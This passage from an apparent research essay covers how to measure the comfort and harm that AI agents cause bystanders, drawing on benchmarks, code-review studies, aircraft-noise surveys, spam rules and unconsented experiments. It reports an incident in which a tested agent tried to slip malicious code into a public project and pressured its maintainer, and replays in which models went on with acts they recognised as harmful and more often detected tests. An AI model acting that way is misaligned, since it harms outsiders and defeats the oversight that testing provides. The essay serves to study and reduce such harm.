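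All of this requires knowing a lot about other people. The basic version doesn't need their names or number, but it does need a realistic set of value functions with probabilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of getting one, though they suggested observing people, running simulations or asking a crowd. People's rewards must also be on comparable scales, so that 20 points of annoyance for the gardener means the same as 20 points of delay for the walker. When others act at the same time as the agent, the method assumes that they follow fixed habits.

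The agent may also have a reason never to finish if the people who come next can expect only negative rewards, because it can avoid its share of those rewards by continuing forever. The researchers proved that this won't happen if rewards are not discounted, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent is always able to finish.

The main limitation for measuring comfort is that the designers made up the gardener's 20 points. The objective shows how an agent could use a measure of people's discomfort, but it doesn't provide one. If the number is wrong, the agent will accommodate preferences that real people don't have.

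### What recent evaluations count

Recent tests of agents built on language models count events, usually in a simulated computer environment, without quantifying anyone's welfare.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, which gives agents 618 everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. It adds complications to the tasks, such as an email from an acquaintance asking for something the user doesn't want. Programs check the log and the final state of the databases for seven kinds of failure. These include attempting a change the task didn't require, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and causing an irreversible effect outside the task.

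BACKDROP comes close to measuring needless actions. In some runs, an app reports an error without showing whether the agent's last change went through. The test separately records whether the agent retried without checking and whether the repeated action took effect twice. The distinction matters to bystanders because a duplicate payment request reaches another person, while a failed retry doesn't.

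But BACKDROP counts only writing as a failure, never reading. An agent that looked through another customer's records while searching for an invoice would not be marked as failing, although that customer might mind very much. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a collection of 150 cases in which coding agents cause unintended harm, does count some reading as harm. One of its examples is a search that goes beyond the intended folders and exposes an unrelated file. Out-of-scope targeting of this kind occurs in 58 per cent of the cases and deletion of data in 51 per cent, and some cases involve both. The researchers chose the cases because they were harmful, so these figures don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

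Both tests count what happens to data. Other people appear in BACKDROP mainly as hazards, such as an acquaintance whose request the agent should resist, and Lia and Dipta describe the resulting harm as harm to the user. The main result also concerns the user, whose tasks were completed less often when all four types of complication were present. The average completion rate across 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent.

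The test ST-WebAgentBench, which *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) lists among earlier work, uses a related score called Completion under Policy. An agent gets credit for a task only if it also follows the stated policies. These policies cover six areas, including the user's consent but not the consent of anyone else the task affects.

*SEAM* (2026) is more directly about harm to people. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, with hazards involving allergies, medication, pregnancy, accessibility and child safety. The agent can recognise each hazard only by combining two harmless-looking facts. An agent ordering lunch might see a guest's nut allergy on one page and the ingredients on another. Everyone in the test is fictitious, so researchers can check whether an agent would have endangered the guest, but they can't ask the guest about anything milder, such as being seated next to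 the kitchen.

### An agent that acted against a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI models on a hacking exercise. The exercise ran on a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

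The incident shows how much a count depends on the unit. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Counts of personal space violations have the same problem when a robot moves back and forth across the boundary. The rate also depends on which runs are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Mythos 5, acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for all the models together.

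AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary before, so a count of disobeyed instructions could have missed the worst behaviour. The investigators had to judge each action against the exercise's intended scope, although GitHub confirmed that some actions also broke its terms of service.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on replays of the incident and on 100 new simulated scenarios. The researchers recorded how often models acted against outsiders and how far the models went. Software simulated the outside world's responses, so no real maintainer took part. The replays measured how often the agent did harm or would have done so, but not what the maintainer experienced.

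AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the original incident, but its count would not include a maintainer who spent an evening dealing with it or felt harassed. AISI and GitHub notified the users the agent had interacted with, so at least some of them could have been asked about such effects.

Two findings from the replays bear on whether such tests can protect bystanders. Most of the models often continued even when, asked separately, they answered that doing so would harm real people. An agent can therefore have the information that *Be Considerate* requires and still not act on it. Newer models from Anthropic took such actions less often, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. This is a problem of ecological validity, much like the one that arises when volunteers know they are in a robot study.

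### How much work agents make for maintainers

Maintainers also receive many ordinary, well-meant pull requests from agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept ("merge"), discuss or reject. A maintainer who receives one from a stranger's agent is a bystander. Pull requests leave public records, so they are one of the few settings where researchers can study on a large scale how much work agents create for other people.

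*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests written by agents and found that 28.3 per cent were merged instantly, which takes maintainers very little effort. In other cases, a maintainer gave feedback and the agent never returned to the pull request. The paper calls the resulting burden an "attention tax".

The records miss part of that burden. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. In most of the rest, the only reviewers were other agents. Going by the paper's counts, a human reviewer appears in 5,350 cases, or 16 per cent. (The paper gives the share of reviewed pull requests with both human and agent reviewers as 40 per cent, but its counts make it 31.)

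A maintainer may have looked at a pull request without recording a review, as the paper points out. If maintainers had spent two minutes on each of the 20,621 pull requests without a recorded review, the data would be missing about 687 hours of work.

Researchers therefore use proxy measures, which have their own weaknesses. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses the number of comments and the time until a merge. Time until a merge overstates the effort if a pull request waits nine days for a maintainer to return from holiday and then takes her ten minutes to review. Neither measure captures the effort if she reads a pull request for an hour and closes it without commenting.

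A human baseline makes such proxies more useful. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, covering 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Most robot studies lack such a comparison. The number of rounds is only a rough measure of reviewers' time, though, because a round may take two minutes or two hours.

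*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) has a more careful baseline. It examines how maintainers' workloads changed after they began using GitHub's AI reviewer, which comments on pull requests automatically. Workloads might have grown anyway, so the researchers compared this change with the change over the same period for maintainers who had not yet adopted the tool. Adopters reviewed about 14 per cent more comments per pull request and 10 per cent more pull requests. If the two effects multiply, adopters reviewed about a quarter more comments in total. But maintainers who adopt the tool are its users, so the study is more useful as a model for measuring bystanders' workload than as evidence of how large that workload is.

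The burden can also affect people who have no contact with an agent. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. If the volume of AI contributions caused this, a student whose first bug fix sits unread is also a bystander, though probably unaware of it.

It may be possible to estimate some of the effort in advance. *Early-Stage Prediction* describes a model that does this from simple features such as the size of a change and the types of file it affects. When the model flagged a fifth of the pull requests, those included 69 per cent of the ones that took the most effort. The model was meant to help maintainers decide what to read, but an agent could presumably run the same check before submitting anything. The agent would then have, at least for effort,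 a rough version of the information about others that *Be Considerate* assumes.

The time a reviewer spends on a change still doesn't show how comfortable she is with it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of reviewing code, and found that they did not reject AI-written contributions on principle. Their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it was limited in scope, explained and properly tested, and whether a person would answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. The researchers call the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". The survey was about decisions and fairness, but it suggests that a maintainer may not mind spending twenty minutes on a change if its author answers her questions, but may resent spending the same time if nobody takes responsibility for it.

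## Estimating comfort when bystanders are unaware or cannot be asked

Unaware bystanders, unlike a maintainer who resents an agent's pull request, don't know that the agent did anything. Suppose an airline's agent, while looking for one passenger's invoice, opens another passenger's records. It reads her address, her travel dates and a note about her epilepsy, but keeps no copy and leaves no trace in her account. A researcher who then measured her comfort would find no discomfort with the agent, because she doesn't know it read her records.

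### Felt comfort, informed comfort and harm

Strictly speaking, the passenger is comfortable. A researcher could also ask how she would feel if someone told her about the agent (her informed comfort, as opposed to her felt comfort), or whether the agent harmed her interests, and the answers can differ.

| What happened | What she feels now | What she would probably feel if told | Harm to her interests |
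|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read her records and kept nothing | Nothing | Uneasy | Disputed |
| The agent kept a copy, which a fraudster later used | Nothing, until the first bill | Angry | Yes |
| The agent noticed that she had paid twice and refunded her | Pleased about the refund | Mixed | She gained money but lost some privacy |
| The agent never opened her records, but she believes it did | Uneasy | Relieved | No |

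Felt comfort is a seriously flawed target for unaware bystanders, because an agent can improve it by hiding what it does. Training an agent to avoid complaints might make it more considerate or more secretive, and the score would be the same either way.

Informed comfort removes the reward for secrecy, but it depends on how people are told. The passenger may react differently to "an AI system opened your file" than to "an automated search opened your file for two seconds and no person saw it". She may also be upset for other reasons, such as worry about what else the airline has let happen. To separate these effects, a researcher could tell a comparison group that a human clerk had opened their records by mistake. The difference between the groups would be a better estimate of how people feel about the agent.

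Philosophers disagree about whether the agent harmed her in the first case. In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. Discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy, he thought, because the betrayal was already bad. By the same reasoning, the agent wronged the passenger when it read about her epilepsy. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter could reply that the bad part was the risk of a leak, and that an agent that reliably forgets what it read has done her no harm.

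Informed comfort seems the best of the three to measure for unaware bystanders, since it still reflects how people feel and doesn't reward concealment. But it can't replace an assessment of harm. A passenger might not mind learning that the airline had shared her travel dates with an insurer, then mind a great deal when her premium went up.

### Asking stand-ins about scenarios

Researchers can estimate informed comfort by describing the act to other people and asking how they would feel. *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (Emami-Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2017) did this for sensors and connected devices, using answers from 1,007 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 14 short scenarios from a set of 380. In one, a smart watch tracks the wearer's position at work and shares it with the manufacturer, which uses it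 to plan escape routes and deletes it at the end of the day. Other scenarios took place in shops, libraries and friends' houses, where the device usually belongs to somebody else.

Participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale. They were asked to assume that they had no further information, so they at least all answered with the same knowledge. Half of the answers about iris scanners were "very uncomfortable", against 8 per cent for temperature sensors. That share was 44 per cent for data collection at home and 17 per cent at work. Participants were also much more comfortable when they thought they would benefit from the use of the data, which suggests that the passenger's reaction would depend on whether the search had led to her refund.

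The researchers then trained a model to predict whether a person would be comfortable with a scenario. It was right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. Both figures count any prediction as correct when the person answered "neither comfortable nor uncomfortable". Without those neutral answers, the model was right 78 per cent of the time and the simple guess 68 per cent. The abstract gives "up to 86%", but no result for comfort in the paper is above 82 per cent.

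The worst mistake for a bystander is a wrong prediction of comfort, because the agent would then go ahead. When neutral answers were excluded, only about 55 per cent of the model's predictions of comfort were correct on average. The researchers calculated this figure for each person and then averaged the results, so people who were rarely comfortable with anything may have lowered it. Even so, the model's predictions are a poor basis for opening someone's records.

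The model also based each prediction on three of the person's own answers to other scenarios. An agent would often lack such answers because the bystander has never been surveyed. The factors that best explained people's comfort with data collection also differed from those that best explained their decisions to allow or refuse it, and Emami-Naeini and colleagues concluded that someone who is comfortable with the collection would not necessarily allow it.

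A similar survey about agents could vary what the agent read, whom it was working for, whether it kept a copy and who benefited. This is an inference from the sensor study, which did not cover agents. The main difficulty would be choosing the scenarios. Combining every option for the sensor study's eight factors gave 126,720 scenarios, many of them nonsensical, and the researchers used 380. Agents are also less predictable than sensors, and can do things that nobody thought to put in a survey. For example, AISI found that an agent had pressured a maintainer during a hacking exercise.

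The stand-ins may also differ from the people affected. Emami-Naeini and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers are more sensitive about privacy than the general public, and that people's reported privacy preferences often differ from their behavior. Both problems matter less when comparing two acts than when estimating how many people would object to one.

### Predicting annoyance from exposure

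Aviation authorities have long estimated the annoyance of people they haven't asked. They survey residents near some airports, plot the share who are highly annoyed against the amount of noise, and use the resulting exposure-response curve to predict annoyance elsewhere. According to *Federal Airport Noise Regulations and Programs* (Tang, 2021), US noise policy relies on a curve that the acoustics consultant T. J. Schultz published in 1978. A federal committee updated it with more data in 1992.

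The measure of exposure is the day-night average sound level. It averages the sound over 24 hours after adding 10 decibels (dB) to anything between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., because noise bothers people more at night. If L is that level, the percentage of people who are highly annoyed is

% highly annoyed = 100 · exp(a + bL) / (1 + exp(a + bL))

The 1992 version has a = −11.13 and b = 0.141. At 65 dB, the exponent is −1.965 and the formula gives 12.3 per cent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats 65 dB as the threshold for significant noise in residential areas.

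Miller, Czech and colleagues (2021) produced a new curve for the FAA in *Analysis of the Neighborhood Environmental Survey*. They chose 20 airports to represent 95 that met their criteria and calculated the noise at each selected address from records of actual flights. Over 12 months from October 2015, they posted questionnaires to residents, and 40 per cent responded. The questionnaire asked how much various things had bothered, disturbed or annoyed people at home over the past year. According to the FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey* page, aircraft noise was one of 13 items, along with others such as litter and crime, so respondents couldn't tell it was the real subject. The researchers counted people as highly annoyed if they chose "very" or "extremely", the top two of five answers.

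| Day-night average | 1992 curve | New survey | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 1.7% | 19.1% | 15.4–23.4% |
| 55 dB | 3.3% | 32.1% | 27.8–36.8% |
| 60 dB | 6.5% | 48.8% | 43.8–53.7% |
| 65 dB | 12.3% | 65.7% | 60.1–70.9% |

Among 10,000 residents at 65 dB, the older curve predicts 1,230 highly annoyed people and the new one 6,570. The new curve has almost the same slope (b = 0.1397) but a much higher intercept (a = −8.4304). The older curve was therefore about right on how quickly the odds of annoyance rise with noise, but it greatly underestimated how many people were annoyed. The survey found 19 per cent highly annoyed at 50 dB, a level the older curve doesn't reach until about 69 dB.

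The cause of the gap is uncertain. The older curve combined aircraft with road and rail traffic and used data from the 1960s to the 1980s. Miller and colleagues also list more frequent flights, changed attitudes and different survey methods as possible causes. The FAA (2021) adds that more people work from home and that social media may have made people more aware of noise. So much changed between the surveys that comparing the curves can't show how much each change contributed.

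Predictions for a particular place can also be wrong even when the national curve is right. At 50 dB, the fitted share of highly annoyed people ranges from about 7 per cent around Miami's airport to about 40 per cent around Tucson's. Climate, ethnicity and poverty did not explain the differences between airports once the researchers had accounted for noise.

Researchers could try the same approach for agents that send messages. Suppose that a company's agents send 60,000 people one message a week, 30,000 people five, and 10,000 people twenty, and that a survey of a few hundred people in each group finds that 2, 8 and 30 per cent are highly annoyed. The company could then estimate that 6,600 of the 100,000 recipients are highly annoyed. Another company could apply the same percentages to its own logs. Extending the method from aircraft noise to messages is an inference that the noise studies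 do not test.

The noise results suggest that the curve may not fit the second company's recipients, just as the noise curve did not fit Tucson, and that it may be out of date within months, since agents change much faster than aircraft. Counting messages also treats a polite reminder and an insulting one as the same dose. Tang mentions a similar criticism of the day-night average, which can hide a few very loud flights. The method is most promising for remote and never-surveyed bystanders who notice what the agent does. It can't estimate the informed comfort of the passenger whose records the agent read, because she would report no annoyance however often it read them.

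### Complaints, blocks and opt-outs

Some bystanders report discomfort without being asked, and email providers already use such reports to decide how to treat senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. For a sender with 5,000 messages reaching inboxes in a day, those limits are 5 and 15 reports. Large senders whose rate goes above 0.3 per cent lose access to help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

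These limits are attractive for agents because they are simple, already in force, and based on reports from the people affected. A developer could also measure discomfort by counting how many recipients block an agent or opt out of its messages, and opting out helps to end the discomfort. Google requires large senders to offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing messages and wants them to act on requests within 48 hours.

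Recipients who don't complain about a message aren't necessarily comfortable with it. Some delete it in annoyance, some never open it, and some don't think reporting it would help. If one in 20 annoyed people files a report, a complaint rate of 0.1 per cent implies that 2 per cent of recipients were annoyed. If only one in 200 does, it implies 20 per cent. The complaint rate alone can't show which estimate is closer, so someone has to survey a sample of the people who didn't complain. According to the FAA, US aviation policy treats complaints and surveys as separate kinds of evidence.

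The choice of denominator may also make the worst senders look better than they are. Microsoft explains in its guidance on Google's figures that the rate compares spam reports with messages that reached the inboxes of active users. Suppose a sender's 10,000 messages are so unwelcome that the filter puts 8,000 of them into spam folders. If recipients report two of the other 2,000, the rate is 0.1 per cent.

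A complaint rate can also fall without anyone feeling better about the messages. Google says that people are more likely to report unwanted mail as spam if it has no one-click unsubscribe. A company that adds one-click unsubscribe may get fewer complaints while annoying just as many people with its first message, so it should count opt-outs and complaints together.

Rules for large senders may also miss agents that each send only a few messages. Google's threshold is close to 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts from one main domain. If a thousand people's agents each sent 50 messages a day from separate domains, they would send 50,000 in total, but none would count as a large sender. No complaint rate includes the airline passenger, because she doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

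### Rules that hosts adopt to protect themselves

The host of a shared service may restrict everyone when the load becomes too great. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

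Such a rule is stronger evidence of a burden than a single complaint, because the host gives something up by adopting it. arXiv exists to distribute papers, so it presumably would not turn them away over a minor irritation. But a rule is a crude measure, because it shows that the workload became more than the host could handle, not how uncomfortable any moderator was. A site with twice as many volunteers might have waited another year. AI is also only part of the cause, and most of the papers presumably come from people using AI tools, not from agents acting alone.

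A rule's details can indicate what bothers the host. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if their papers contain evidence of unchecked language model output, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. That rule targets careless papers, while the October limit applies regardless of how carefully a paper was prepared.

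The limit therefore creates new bystanders, such as a careful author with three papers ready in the same month. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, and that even rejected papers count towards it. It may also be easy to avoid, since the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, some 4 per cent more than in September. A researcher who inferred from the new rule that the moderators' burden had eased would have been wrong, at least in the first month.

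### Language models that play the respondents

An agent may have to decide within seconds whether an act would bother someone, which leaves no time for a survey. It could instead use a language model to predict the person's answer. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it predict that person's answers to a long-running social survey. The model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. People repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the model's accuracy was about 85 per cent of their own consistency.

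When the researchers replaced the interview with basic facts such as age, sex and political views, the figure fell to about 71 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant to a bystander who has never been surveyed, let alone interviewed for two hours. An agent might know even less about the owner of an email address.

A later test by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, was less encouraging. It compared people with "digital twins", simulations given hundreds of each person's earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. The two results are compatible because a model can match many answers by giving the most common one, but a high correlation requires predicting who differs from the average. In robot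 research, Gemini predicted a person's ratings better when given four of that person's earlier ratings.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's, so they can underestimate how many people feel rare but severe discomfort. Suppose that discomfort on a scale from 1 to 7 follows a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2.3 per cent of people would then score 6 or above. Among simulated respondents with the same average but a standard deviation of 1, only 0.13 per cent would.

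Language models have improved greatly since both studies, but their simulated answers still need to be checked against real ones, which are missing for unaware bystanders. If the same model runs the agent and simulates the bystander, it may also make the same mistake in both roles. For example, if it doesn't treat a note about epilepsy as sensitive, the agent may open the file and the simulated passenger may say that she doesn't mind. Until someone has compared simulated answers with those of people whom an agent actually affected, simulation is safer for finding possible objections than for concluding that there are none.

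### Telling people afterwards

The most direct way to learn how the passenger would feel if told is to tell her and ask. Suppose the airline's log shows that its agent opened 100,000 passenger records it didn't need. The airline picks 600 of those passengers at random, tells them what happened and asks how they feel. If 240 reply and 96 of them are uncomfortable, the estimate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

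The margin of error only covers chance differences in who was sampled. If everyone who didn't answer the letter was comfortable, the true share of people who were uncomfortable is 16 per cent, and if they were all uncomfortable, it is 76 per cent. Miller and colleagues had the same problem with their 40 per cent response rate. They adjusted their results for what they knew about the households that didn't reply and found almost no change, but acknowledged that those households could still differ in how annoyed they were. The airline could telephone some of the people who didn't answer, although that would disturb them again.

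Disclosure has drawbacks that the other methods avoid. It can distress people over an act that had no other consequences, and the airline has to use their contact details to apologise for having used their records. It also requires a reliable log of the agent's actions, because without one nobody knows whom to write to. Someone independent should write the letter, because the airline has an interest in wording it so that few people object.

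Still, many people seem to want to be informed. In the sensor study, 41 per cent of participants said unprompted that being informed would help them feel comfortable. When Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked how often people would like a summary of all the data collection in their 14 scenarios, 63 per cent chose monthly, 23 per cent daily and 6 per cent never. People were also more likely to want notice of the practices that made them uncomfortable, which organisations have the most reason not to disclose.

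However, telling only a sample is hard to justify, because the other 99,400 passengers have as good a claim as the 600 sampled to know that an agent read their records. A better design would notify everyone and survey a random sample. That would also prevent the airline from using reassuring survey results as a reason not to tell the rest.

### Experiments on people who had not agreed

Filming passers-by without their consent is common in robot field studies. Two experiments went further by acting on people who didn't know they were taking part.

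In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, at the University of Minnesota, tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they emailed maintainers small changes that appeared to fix a bug but would have introduced a flaw. They described the work in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*.

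The researchers defended the study by saying that they were studying the review process rather than individual reviewers, and that the university's ethics board had determined that it was not human subjects research. Warning the maintainers would have put them on their guard. The researchers also said that they had kept each change to a few lines and had stepped in once a maintainer approved one, so that no flaw entered the kernel.

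Maintainers objected that the researchers had wasted their time and abused their trust. In April 2021, another member of the group sent in changes that looked to reviewers like more of the same, although the group said they came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, then banned contributions from the university, and developers re-examined more than 400 of its earlier changes, which almost certainly took far more effort than reading the original few lines. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. An estimate of the study's burden that covered only the experiment itself would have missed most of it.

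Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on a Reddit forum, r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they used another model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailored the argument to that person.

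The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that AI persuasion was a danger worth understanding, and that a realistic test required people not to know. They said they had read each comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plans and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

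The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Many members were furious. The moderators argued that people had not come to the forum to be experimented on, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts instead of experimenting on members. The researchers decided not to publish. The angry comments are evidence of low informed comfort, but they came only from members who chose to comment. Surveying a random sample of the people the accounts had answered would have given much better evidence.

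The Zurich experiment gives a good reason not to judge agents by felt comfort alone. While it was running, the people who replied to the accounts had no reason to feel uneasy about talking to an AI system. Judging by felt comfort would therefore imply that the deception was harmless until the moderators revealed it, and that the moderators caused the discomfort, which few people would accept.

Researchers could have asked for permission at a higher level. The leaders of the kernel project might have agreed to a test without telling the reviewers when it would happen. A forum could let members sign up for a period when some comments may come from AI systems. People who sign up probably mind such comments less than others do, so the results would understate discomfort, but nobody would take part against their will.

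There is also less need for secrecy when measuring comfort than when measuring persuasion or the quality of code review. Once people know that a comment came from a machine, a researcher can no longer observe whether it would have fooled them, but informed comfort is how people feel when they do know. Organisations that run agents already have logs of real actions that affected people without their knowledge, and a researcher can start with those instead of deceiving anyone new.
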